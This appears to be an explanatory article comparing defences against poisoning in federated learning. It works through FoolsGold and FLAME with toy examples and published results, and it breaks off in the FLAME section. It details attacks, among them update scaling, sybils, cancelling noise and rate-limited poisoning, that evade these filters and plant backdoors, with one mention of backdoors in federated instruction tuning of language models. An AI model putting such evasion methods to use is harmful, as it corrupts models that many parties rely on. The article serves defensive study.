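# Filtering client updates before aggregation in federated learning: FoolsGold, FLAME, DeepSight, spectral filtering and FLTrust compared

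## How federated learning works and how a client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without requiring them to hand it over. A central server keeps the shared model. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. They train the model on their own data and send back only the changes, which the server averages. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Google later used it for next-word prediction on Android, and WeBank used it to predict credit risk, according to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

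Because clients keep their training data private, the server can't check it. A client can train on false data or make up its update, and the server receives a list of numbers either way. One defence is a filter, which the server uses to inspect each update before averaging and to drop or give less weight to those that seem malicious. FoolsGold, FLAME, DeepSight, spectral filtering and FLTrust are all such filters, but they rest on different assumptions about how malicious clients differ from honest ones.

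### One training round

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of adjustable numbers, which one can treat as a single vector w. The procedure of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model w.
2. Each client k starts from w and trains on its own data, usually for several steps, which gives it a local model wₖ.
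3. The client returns its update, the difference Δₖ = wₖ − w.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to w. This step is aggregation.

In the original version a client with more data counts for more:

w_new = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total over the clients in the round. The trouble is that the client reports nₖ itself. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, point out that a malicious client can claim a huge dataset to amplify its update, and like much other work on backdoors they give all K clients in the round the same weight:

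w_new = w + (1/K) Σₖ Δₖ

The worked examples below also use equal weights. Equal weights prevent a client from gaining influence by lying about the size of its dataset, but an attacker who registers five clients still gets five times the weight of a single client. Security researchers use the term "sybils" for multiple identities that one attacker runs towards one aim.

### What an attacker can aim for

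Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. It usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Targeted attacks change the model's behaviour on chosen inputs and leave it unchanged on others to avoid detection.

Label flipping is the simplest targeted attack. The attacker relabels examples of one class as another and trains on them, so that the shared model learns to classify, say, every 1 as a 7. A backdoor is narrower because the model gives the attacker's chosen output only when the input carries a trigger, and handles other inputs normally. The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or a feature that some images already contain. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes image classifiers that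 label any car with a racing stripe as a bird, without the attacker having to alter the image.

Two numbers measure a targeted attack. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of attacked inputs for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a competent attacker barely changes it.

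### Poisoning the data or poisoning the update

Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, the client runs the prescribed training on a corrupted dataset. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any vector, even one that no dataset would produce. A model poisoner can therefore carry out any data-poisoning attack and can also alter the resulting update before sending it.

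Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared data poisoning with direct manipulation of the update on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To reach an attack success rate of 50%, an attacker needed 400 malicious participants with data poisoning but only 8 with direct manipulation.

Most of that gap comes from scaling. Averaging dilutes a single poisoned update among the honest ones, so the attacker multiplies it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server takes a fixed weighted average with a nonzero weight for every client, one client that knows the others' updates can force the result to be any vector U. With K equally weighted clients, it sends K·U minus the sum of the other updates. Suppose three honest clients send (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and a fourth wants the average to be (0,−1,0). It sends 4·(0,−1,0) − (1,1,1)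 = (−1,−5,−1), which makes the average exactly (0,−1,0). An attacker who cannot see the other updates can still multiply its own by a factor well above 1. Cao and colleagues call this the Scaling attack.

### Two sybils against ten honest clients

An attacker who can add clients does not need to scale its updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), which introduced FoolsGold, opens with a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held all the examples of one digit and no others. They trained a one-layer classifier together for 3,000 rounds, each computing its update from 50 randomly chosen examples per round. Fung and colleagues then added one or two sybils whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s.

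| Sybils added | Accuracy on the other nine digits | Accuracy on 1s | 1s read as 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 89.4% | 60.7% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 0.0% | 96.2% |

The malicious share, meaning the fraction of participating clients that the attacker controls, was only two in twelve. But only one honest client had any 1s, so the sybils outnumbered the honest clients two to one on that digit. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell by 1.4 percentage points, which an operator could easily attribute to chance. The experiment makes the attack look easier than it would usually be, since few real deployments give a whole class to a single client. Fung and colleagues draw a more general condition from it, that the attacker must have more influence on the target class than all the honest clients who hold it combined. A few sybils may be enough to meet that condition for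 a rare class.

### Direction, length and clipping

An update, being a vector, has a length and a direction, and most filters look at one or both. The length of a vector a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For direction the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, whatever the lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

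The server can easily limit the length of an update by clipping it. If an update a is longer than a bound S, the server multiplies it by S/‖a‖, which reduces its length to S. Otherwise, the server leaves it unchanged. The scaled update (−1,−5,−1) from above has a length of about 5.2. Clipped to length 1, it is roughly (−0.19,−0.96,−0.19), and the average of the four clients is then about (0.20,0.01,0.20) instead of (0,−1,0). The attacker still cancels almost all of the second client's contribution but no longer determines the whole average.

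Direction is harder to correct, because the server would need to know the right one. It is also harder for the attacker to disguise. Fung and colleagues argue that sybils can change the length of their updates at will, but that turning them away from the poisoned objective weakens the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sort poisoned models by direction and length. Some point in an unusual direction, typically after heavy training on poisoned data. Others have a normal direction but are too long, because the attacker scaled them up. An attacker who constrains the training carefully can also produce a poisoned model that differs little from the honest ones in angle or length, though it then moves the average less.

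### Honest clients that disagree

Poisoning is hard to manage because honest updates often differ from one another, since clients hold different data. Such data are called non-IID, meaning they are not "independent and identically distributed" across clients. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways clients' data can differ: in what the inputs look like, in how common each label is, in which label goes with a given input, and in how much data each client has. A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly differ in most of these ways.

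Researchers usually simulate the uneven labels by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. Lowering the distribution's parameter α takes clients from a nearly even mix of classes to one dominated by a few. α matters when comparing papers, since published work has used values from 0.2 to 0.9, according to *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences.

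Plain averaging works surprisingly well even when client updates disagree. McMahan and colleagues split MNIST among 100 clients so that most had examples of only two digits. In one configuration, the model still reached 99% accuracy, though it took 229 rounds, compared with 20 when the data was shuffled first. The server therefore shouldn't remove honest updates just because they point in different directions, since each carries information from data that the other clients lack.

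### Where a filter sits

Dao and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Some defences change how honest clients train, and others act on the finished global model. Between these stages, they place FLAME and DeepSight among the defences that screen updates before aggregation, and FoolsGold and FLTrust among those that change the aggregation rule. FoolsGold and FLTrust mostly reweight clients rather than exclude them. The difference between screening and reweighting matters little to someone running a server, since both methods judge each client separately. Both also need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents because it is a privacy protocol that reveals only the sum.

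Robust averaging rules are the older alternative. They replace the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot drag far, and they need not decide who is malicious. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two that work on each coordinate separately:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients.
- The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values, then averages what remains.

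Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares updates as whole vectors. The operator sets f, the number of malicious clients out of n that Krum should withstand. For each update, the server sums the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the lowest total. Krum's robustness proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so malicious clients must be a minority.

The guarantees for all three rules assume that honest clients draw their data from one common distribution. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed how Krum and the median can fail without this assumption. If about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest −1, the true mean is about 0, but both rules return +1 or −1. They also trained on MNIST with 20 clients, no attacker, and some digits much rarer than others. When the clients'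 data differed, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The models trained under the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

The other alternative is to repair the model after training. NIST lists pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean a model once someone has detected a backdoor in it. The weakness of repair is that the server has to suspect the model first, and by then the poisoned and honest contributions are mixed together, whereas a filter acts before they are combined.

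### Which updates are suspect?

The server therefore has to decide which updates to distrust even though honest updates also differ from one another. Dang and colleagues warn that rules built for tightly clustered honest updates can reject useful clients with minority data, or accept malicious updates that resemble honest outliers.

*STAR-FL* (2026), a recent defence, starts from the observation that honest updates diverge because the data behind them diverge, while poisoned updates resemble each other because the attackers share a goal. It also cautions against assuming that the smaller cluster of updates is the malicious one. Krum takes nearly the opposite approach and distrusts updates that lie far from the rest. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, a variant that discards the f updates with the worst scores and averages the rest, removed honest clients when they varied more than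 sybils did.

Some malicious updates cannot be detected by inspecting them one at a time. In the "mimic" attack devised by Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. Each copy is identical to an honest update, but together they over-represent that client's data. With 5 malicious clients among 25 and data that differed between clients, accuracy fell to 37.33% under Krum and 64.27% under the median, while plain averaging kept 92.73%. Detection is also difficult when poisoned examples are spread thinly across many clients. In tests on language models, *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) found that Krum and a frequency-based filter held the attack success rate near zero while clean clients were the majority. Both defenses failed once the poison was widespread, because updates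 carrying a little of it looked normal.

### Two examples to carry forward

Two small sets of updates make the problem concrete. Real updates have thousands to billions of coordinates, and these have three.

| Client | Example A (different data) | Example B (similar data) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Honest 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28, 0) |
| Honest 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.96, 0, 0.28) |
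| Malicious 1 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Malicious 2 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Every update has length 1, so clipping to length 1 changes nothing and only direction can tell the clients apart.

Example A resembles the MNIST experiment. Each honest client teaches the model something the other two know nothing about, so the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. The malicious clients are sybils that send identical updates, with a similarity of 1. They push against honest client 2 (similarity −0.8) and partly along with honest client 1 (0.6). The plain average is

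( (1 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5, (1 − 0.8 − 0.8)/5, 1/5 ) = (0.44, −0.12, 0.2)

The honest clients alone would have produced (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The second coordinate, which honest client 2 was trying to raise, now moves backwards.

Robust averaging does not solve the problem in Example A. The coordinate-wise median is (0.6, 0, 0), which stops the backward movement but removes the contributions of honest clients 2 and 3. Krum does worse than the plain average. With f = 1, the largest value its proof allows for five clients, each sybil scores 0.8, honest client 1 scores 1.6 and the other two score 4. The server therefore adopts the lowest-scoring update, (0.6, −0.8, 0), which is the attacker's. Krum's guarantee does not cover two attackers among five clients, but it fails here because the sybils are each other's nearest neighbours.

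In Example B the honest clients hold similar data, and their updates have similarities between 0.92 and 0.96. The two attackers have different aims, so their updates are at right angles to each other, and neither has a similarity above 0.28 with any honest client. The plain average is (0.584, 0.256, 0.256), compared with about (0.97, 0.09, 0.09) for the honest clients alone. The older rules do well here. Krum returns (1, 0, 0), the update of honest client 1, and the median is (0.96, 0, 0).

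## FoolsGold: reducing the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other

In Example A, only the sybils send identical updates. The FoolsGold filter checks for this kind of resemblance, and the more closely a client's updates match those of another client, the less weight the server gives them. Fung and colleagues proposed it in 2018. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020), presented at the security conference RAID, describes a revised version and makes narrower claims for it.

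FoolsGold assumes that sybils share an aim, so their updates are more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differ. It therefore reduces the weight of updates that closely resemble others, which Krum is more likely to select. Adding sybils doesn't help the attacker the way it does under Krum, because each one submits another near-copy. The operator doesn't have to guess how many clients are malicious, and the defence can work even when well over half of them are.

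FoolsGold requires the server to see each client's update, which rules out secure aggregation, and clients must train in synchronised rounds. Each class must also appear in at least one honest client's data, because otherwise nothing in the updates opposes the attack. Fung and colleagues did not consider attackers who scale up their updates, reasoning that other defences already catch unusual lengths. FoolsGold compares only the directions of updates, so a client that keeps its full weight can send an update of any length, and operators should therefore clip updates as well.

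### From updates to weights

The server first sums the updates each client has sent so far. For client i, this history is Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ, where Δᵢ,ₜ is the client's update in round t. Clients compute their updates from small random batches of examples, so two sybils with the same aim may send quite different updates in any one round. In the sum, the random parts tend to cancel, while the part due to the shared aim remains.

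Next the server computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between every pair of histories. It compares only the output layer, because the effect of a deep network's earlier layers on the output is harder to interpret. Within the output layer, it favours the parameters that are largest in the current global model, because these have the most influence on predictions. Fung and colleagues call them indicative features. The server can either discard all but the largest parameters (the "hard" filter) or weight each one by its size (the "soft" filter). Without such a filter, sybils could make themselves look different by changing parameters that affect neither the attack nor the model's accuracy.

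Each client then gets a score vᵢ, its highest similarity to any other client. One close match is therefore enough to make a client suspect, however many other clients it differs from.

An honest client may resemble a sybil by accident, especially if it holds real examples of the class the attacker is aiming for. FoolsGold therefore includes a step called pardoning. Whenever vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, the server replaces sᵢⱼ with

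sᵢⱼ · vᵢ / vⱼ

If client i somewhat resembles client j, but j resembles another client more closely, the server reduces i's similarity score with j. It doesn't change j's scores. The pseudocode in the 2018 paper has a misprint that compares vᵢ with itself in this step. The RAID version has the correct condition.

The server turns similarity into a weight by inverting it,

αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

and then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one client has a weight of 1. This rescaling prevents the server from penalising everyone when all clients are equally alike.

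The last step pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the logit function:

αᵢ ← κ · ( ln( αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) ) + 0.5 )

The server clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each client's update from the current round, not its history, by αᵢ and adds the products to the global model.

The confidence parameter κ controls how sharp the last step is. At κ = 1, the value in the main experiments, a client with a rescaled weight below about 0.38 gets a final weight of 0, and one above about 0.62 gets 1. Raising κ to 2 lowers the threshold for full weight to 0.5 and leaves the threshold for zero unchanged. Both papers have an appendix with formulas for setting κ from the expected similarity between clients, but these agree with the algorithm only at κ = 1, so the algorithm is the better guide for tuning κ. As κ rises above 1, the range that gives partial weights widens in the formulas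 but narrows in the algorithm.

### What fails without each step

Fung and colleagues removed history, pardoning and the logit step one at a time, each in a test where they expected its absence to matter. The table shows the result with each step before the arrow and the result without it after the arrow.

| Step removed | Test | Overall error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | MNIST, 5 sybils, 80% of their data poisoned, one example per batch | 13.6% → 17.8% | 0.26% → 35.3% |
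| Pardoning | KDDCup, several attacks on one target class | 4.10% → 19.8% | 0.57% → 0% |
| Logit | MNIST, 990 sybils | 15.6% → 47.3% | 0.18% → 92.9% |

Comparing clients' update histories matters when single updates are noisy. When sybils used one example per batch and mixed in some honest data, their updates varied enough from round to round to evade a comparison of only the current updates.

Pardoning protects honest clients. In a test on KDDCup, a collection of network traffic records, the attackers labelled five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. Without pardoning, the attack failed completely, but the error on normal traffic rose from 19.7% to 99.9%. The server had in effect shut out the honest client that held normal traffic, because its updates resembled the attackers'.

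The logit step is needed because the small weights of many sybils can add up. Suppose the sybils' histories have a similarity of 0.99 to one another. Inversion gives each sybil a weight of 0.01, which is harmless if there are two of them. With 990 sybils, the weights add up to 9.9, while the one honest client holding the attacked digit has a weight of at most 1. The logit step turns 0.01 into about −4.1, which the server then sets to 0.

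### The two examples, line by line

For the worked examples, treat the single round as the whole history, give every coordinate equal importance and set κ = 1. Example A, where the honest clients hold different data, goes as follows:

| Example A | Honest 1 | Honest 2 | Honest 3 | Malicious 1 | Malicious 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pardoning | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
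| Inverted | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 1.08 | +∞ | +∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Final weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Honest client 1 has a similarity of 0.6 to both sybils, but the sybils have a similarity of 1 to each other, so pardoning multiplies 0.6 by 0.6/1, which lowers it to 0.36. Without pardoning, client 1's weight would have been about 0.09, and the model would have lost most of that client's contribution. The rescaling step always produces at least one weight of exactly 1, whose logit is infinite, so an implementation has to cap the weights before taking the logarithm.

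The weighted updates add up to (1, 1, 1). Dividing by the total weight of 3 gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), the same result the honest clients would have produced alone. The median and Krum both failed on this example.

In Example B, the honest clients hold similar data and the attackers have different aims:

| Example B | Honest 1 | Honest 2 | Honest 3 | Malicious 1 | Malicious 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
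| Highest similarity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| After pardoning | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Inverted | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rescaled | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | −2.59 | −2.59 | −2.59 | +∞ | +∞ |
| Final weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The attackers now fully determine the average, which is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The first coordinate, on which the honest clients agree almost perfectly, is 0, whereas plain averaging kept it at 0.584. Pardoning even helps the attackers here, because each attacker's closest match is an honest client that resembles another client more closely.

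With no attackers present, the three honest clients of Example B would each have an inverted weight of 0.04, and rescaling would restore it to 1. A test without an attack would therefore not reveal the problem. But if Malicious 1 alone joins them, it gets a weight of 1 and the honest clients get 0, because the server rescales every weight relative to that of the least similar client.

### Experiments with many sybils

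Fung and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, KDDCup, the face collection VGGFace2 (reduced to its ten most frequent people) and a set of Amazon reviews. Each class had one honest client, which held all the data for that class, so there were 10 honest clients for MNIST and VGGFace2, 23 for KDDCup and 50 for Amazon. This is the most favorable arrangement for FoolsGold, which assumes that honest clients' updates differ from each other.

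Fung and colleagues also switched off both the history and the feature filter in these experiments, and tested them separately. Most of the published results therefore come from a simpler filter than the full algorithm, one that compares only the current round's updates, then applies pardoning, inversion, rescaling and the logit step. Anyone reproducing the results or comparing them with another implementation needs to check which version is running.

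The conference slides of Fung and colleagues give exact results for two of the datasets:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | VGGFace2 accuracy | VGGFace2 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain averaging | 91% | – | 75% | – |
| None, FoolsGold | 92% | – | 78% | – |
| 5 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 990 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | not given | not given |
| 1 attacker | 74% | 23% | 62% | 44% |

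In the 990-sybil test, 99% of the clients were malicious, so no rule that relies on an honest majority could have worked. Each sybil computed its update from a random part of the poisoned data, so the updates were not identical. The sybils were still the easiest kind to detect, because all 990 pursued the same attack and did not try to hide it.

Fung and colleagues also compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, adding between zero and nine sybils to ten honest clients. They told Multi-Krum the true number of sybils, which no operator would know. It still failed once the sybils exceeded about a third of the clients, while FoolsGold still worked with nine. The RAID version of the paper also tested the median and the trimmed mean, and both failed as the number of sybils rose. The results were similar for a backdoor in which a white pixel in the corner of an image made the model read any digit as a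 7. The results also changed little when clients sent an update after several training steps instead of after every one.

Flipping labels between other digits worked no better than flipping 1s to 7s. Fung and colleagues tried all ninety pairs of original and false labels on MNIST with five sybils, and no attack had a success rate above 2%.

### Honest clients with overlapping data

Example B raises the question of what happens when honest clients hold similar data. Fung and colleagues tested this with ten honest clients and five sybils on MNIST and VGGFace2. Each client's data combined examples from a single class with an even mix of all classes. They varied the proportions separately for honest clients and sybils, using five levels for each. In the most mixed setting, only 10% of a sybil's data was poisoned.

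Fung and colleagues measured attack success rates of at most 0.3% on MNIST and 1.2% on VGGFace2 across all 25 combinations. They attribute this to random batches, which keep honest updates dissimilar even when the clients draw on the same mix of classes, and to the poisoned examples, which make the sybils' updates resemble each other.

This is reassuring about groups of sybils, but it doesn't cover Example B. All five sybils had the same aim, so their updates resembled each other whatever the honest clients did. The grid also shows only attack success, and a filter can stop an attack while discarding much of the honest clients' work, as happened in the KDDCup test without pardoning. Using history may make this problem worse for honest clients with similar data, because summing updates over many rounds cancels the random differences between them too.

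Batch size matters for the same reason, since smaller batches give noisier updates. Fung and colleagues varied it from 1 to 100 on MNIST and KDDCup, and from 1 to 20 on the Amazon reviews. The attack success rate stayed at or near zero except on the Amazon reviews at a batch size of 1, where it reached 4.76%. They attribute this to the dataset's 10,000 features, which make similarities between updates more variable.

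### A single attacker

FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having no partner with similar updates, which makes it look like any other client. That explains why some attacks succeed, but not why accuracy on MNIST falls from 92% to 74%. In the earlier experiment with one sybil, plain averaging kept 89.4% accuracy on the other nine digits.

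Example A suggests a reason for the drop. If we remove one of the two sybils and recompute the weights, honest client 1 and the remaining attacker are each other's closest match, with a similarity of 0.6. Pardoning has no effect here, because it helps a client only when the client it resembles has an even closer match elsewhere. Both end up with a weight of about 0.09, so the server mostly ignores the honest client's update as well as the attacker's.

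In the experiments with one attacker on KDDCup, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. With one client planting the white-pixel backdoor on MNIST, the attack success rate was 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model recognised 7s poorly. An operator who monitored only the attack success rate would have missed this drop in accuracy.

Fung and colleagues suggest running FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum, set to f = 1 so that it removes one client per round. They tested this on MNIST against five sybils and a lone attacker that sent the vector leading straight to the poisoned model.

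| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 69.9% | 0.10% |
| Multi-Krum, f = 1 | 77.8% | 98.2% |
| Both | 91.6% | 0.21% |

In this test, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum together did what neither could do alone. But the test had exactly one lone attacker, and f, the number of clients Multi-Krum removes in every round, was also set to one. Multi-Krum removes that many clients even when no one is attacking.

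With f = 1, the combination fails on both worked examples. In Example A, Multi-Krum removes honest client 2 or 3, since they are the furthest from the others. In Example B, it removes one attacker and leaves the other, to which FoolsGold then gives all the weight. Setting f = 2 fixes Example B but removes both honest clients 2 and 3 from Example A. The combination also requires the number of attackers, or at least of those who don't resemble each other, as a parameter, which FoolsGold was meant to avoid.

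### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works will try to make the sybils' updates look different from each other, for example by mixing honest data into the poisoned data. Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with between 20% and 80% of the sybils' data poisoned, and also with a second label-flipping attack mixed in. The average attack success rate never exceeded 0.3%.

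Changing the updates directly works better. Two sybils can agree on a random vector ζ and send

v₁ = a₁ + ζ and v₂ = a₂ − ζ

where a₁ and a₂ are their poisoned updates. The noise makes the two less similar but cancels when the server adds them up, so the attack loses nothing. An attacker with more sybils can use several such pairs, with noise vectors at right angles to each other.

Suppose the model in Example A had a fourth parameter with no influence on its predictions, and the sybils sent (0.6, −0.8, 0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8, 0, −1). Their similarity would drop from 1 to 0, and FoolsGold would give each of them a weight of about 0.81, the same as honest client 1. The second coordinate of the weighted sum would then be about −0.3, so the model would again move in the opposite direction to honest client 2's update on that coordinate.

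The feature filter counters this attack by ignoring parameters like the fourth one. Models trained on MNIST have many such parameters because the borders of the images are almost always black. The cancelling-noise attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but its success rate fell to nearly zero when FoolsGold compared only the most indicative 10% or fewer. At 1%, accuracy began to suffer because honest clients also looked alike on so few parameters. The soft filter did about as well as the hard filter at its best setting, and it does not require choosing a cut-off. The main experiments did not use a feature filter, so an operator who copies their configuration will not have this protection.

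The more serious attack limits how often the sybils send poisoned updates. The attacker computes the similarity between its own sybils' histories, just as the server does. It picks a threshold M and lets a sybil send a poisoned update only while that sybil's highest similarity to the others is at or below M. Otherwise the sybil sends noise. A lower M makes the sybils harder to detect, but they poison less often, so the attacker needs more of them. If each sybil sends poisoned updates in only a quarter of the rounds, it takes four to match the influence of one that always does.

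Fung and colleagues measured this trade-off with two sybils on MNIST, with the soft filter on. FoolsGold detected the attack when M was above 0.27. Below that, an attack with enough sybils could succeed. At M = 0.01, the attacker needed at least 10 sybils for every honest client whose data opposed the attack, whereas under plain averaging the sybils only need to outnumber those clients.

The protection offered by a factor of ten depends on how easily an attacker can create accounts. It is substantial if each client is a hospital with a contract, but may be very small for a phone app with open registration. The attacker in the main experiments had 990 sybils, which at ten to one could overcome 99 opposing clients. Fung and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know how many honest clients oppose the attack or what data they hold, and so has to guess both M and the number of sybils.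 They suggest making the guess harder by comparing random subsets of the history or of each client's contributions, but they did not test this.

### What the RAID version changed

The 2020 version keeps the same algorithm, apart from the corrected misprint, and mainly changes the claims. Fung and colleagues now sort sybils by their training data, how closely they coordinate and whether they stay in the system. They present FoolsGold as a defence only against targeted poisoning by "clones", which are sybils that train on the same poisoned dataset and remain throughout training.

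FoolsGold relies on each client's update history, so it is limited when clients don't stay. A sybil that re-registers under a new name starts with an empty history, and the server can't connect it to its earlier updates. The same problem would arise without an attack in a large phone deployment where most clients take part only once or twice. Their history is little more than the current update, which is roughly what the main experiments tested.

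The RAID version also introduces "training inflation", an attack in which sybils keep training from ending rather than target the model's predictions. They manipulate the measurements the server uses to decide when to stop, such as the size of the average update. Five sybils among ten honest clients could prolong training on MNIST indefinitely, and Multi-Krum set to f = 2 did not prevent it. Fung and colleagues do not offer FoolsGold as a remedy for this attack.

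The server compares every pair of clients. With 50 clients, this took less than 1.5 seconds, which was negligible next to the time needed to train a deep network on a graphics processor. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also uses similarity-based weighting in SybilWall, a defence for networks without a server, where participants aggregate models among themselves.

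In their conclusion, Fung and colleagues list the strategies that FoolsGold does not defend against well. These include cancelling noise and rate-limited poisoning, which they tested, and distributed backdoors, in which each attacker plants a different piece of the trigger. These backdoor attackers share a goal but do not train on the same poisoned data.

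## FLAME: keeping the majority cluster, then clipping and adding noise

FoolsGold gave all the weight to the attackers in Example B because the honest clients' updates resembled each other. FLAME treats resemblance as a sign of honesty instead. In each round, the server finds the most tightly packed group that contains more than half the clients and rejects the rest. It then clips the remaining updates, averages them and adds random noise to the average.

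Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to defend against backdoors. The filter should remove poisoned models that point in an unusual direction, clipping should shrink those that are too long, and noise should reduce the remaining effect of those that look like honest models. They expect the filter to miss some attackers. They assume the attacker controls fewer than half the clients, knows how the server works and can send any model. The server keeps no history, so unlike FoolsGold it loses no information when clients come and go. The server needs to see each client's model, although Nguyen and colleagues also built an encrypted version.

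### Finding groups by density

The filter uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that sorts points into groups and, unlike simpler algorithms such as k-means, does not need the number of groups in advance. Some earlier filters divided the clients into two groups and dropped the smaller one, which removes honest clients when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also defeat such a filter by sending some random models as decoys. K-means then puts the decoys in one group and the backdoored models in the other with the honest ones.

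HDBSCAN looks for regions where points lie close together. Imagine linking every pair of points closer than some distance, and raising that distance gradually from zero. At first every point stands alone. Then the densest regions link up into groups, and the groups merge until they include every point. HDBSCAN records all these mergers and picks out the groups that last longest. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python implementation, breaks the procedure into steps that amount to the following:

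1. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is large where points are sparse. Then replace the distance d(a, b) between any two points with max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}. This pushes isolated points away from all others, so that a stray point is less likely to form a bridge between two groups.
2. Link the points in order of increasing distance and record each merger.
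3. Go through the mergers in reverse, starting from the single group that contains everything. If a piece with fewer than m points breaks off, treat those points as having fallen out of the group. Only if both pieces have at least m points does the group split in two.
4. Score each group by its stability, Σₚ (λₚ − λ_birth), where λ is 1 divided by the distance, λ_birth is the value at which the group appeared and λₚ the value at which point p left it. Select the groups with the highest scores, but never a group together with one of its own subgroups. Points outside the selected groups are outliers.

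McInnes and Healy, whose implementation FLAME follows, define the minimum cluster size m and the other quantities formally in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017).

### Why the minimum is just over half

With n clients, FLAME sets the minimum cluster size m to n/2 + 1. Two groups can't both contain more than half the clients, so there is only one cluster. Attackers can't form a second cluster no matter how many different backdoors they plant, and Nguyen and colleagues expect their models to end up as outliers. They reason that the majority group will be honest because most clients are. That doesn't quite follow, since a group of 51 out of 100 clients can include 49 attackers.

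FLAME also sets k to 1, which turns off the first step. No point is closer than the nearest neighbour, so the adjusted distance always equals the original one and no longer protects against bridges. The rest of the algorithm then amounts to raising the linking distance until some linked group contains more than half the clients, keeping that group and rejecting everyone else.

The rule follows from how the software labels points. In Debian's *_tree.pyx*, a copy of scikit-learn's clustering code, a lone cluster keeps only the points that stay in it until it breaks up. The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues describes choosing between several majority groups by their stability, but this code has only one cluster to choose.

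The filter will probably reject clients in every round, often close to half, whether or not anyone is attacking. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, the library does not return a single cluster by default. FLAME's minimum cluster size allows only one cluster, so the library labels every client an outlier unless the operator turns on `allow_single_cluster`.

### The two examples

The worked examples use cosine distances between updates. The minimum cluster size is 3 (5/2 + 1, rounded down), k is 1, a single cluster is allowed and all other settings are defaults.

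| | Example A (different data) | Example B (similar data) |
|---|---|---|
| First links | the two sybils at 0, then honest client 1 at 0.4 | the three honest clients at 0.04 |
| Distance at which the others would join | 1 | 0.72 |
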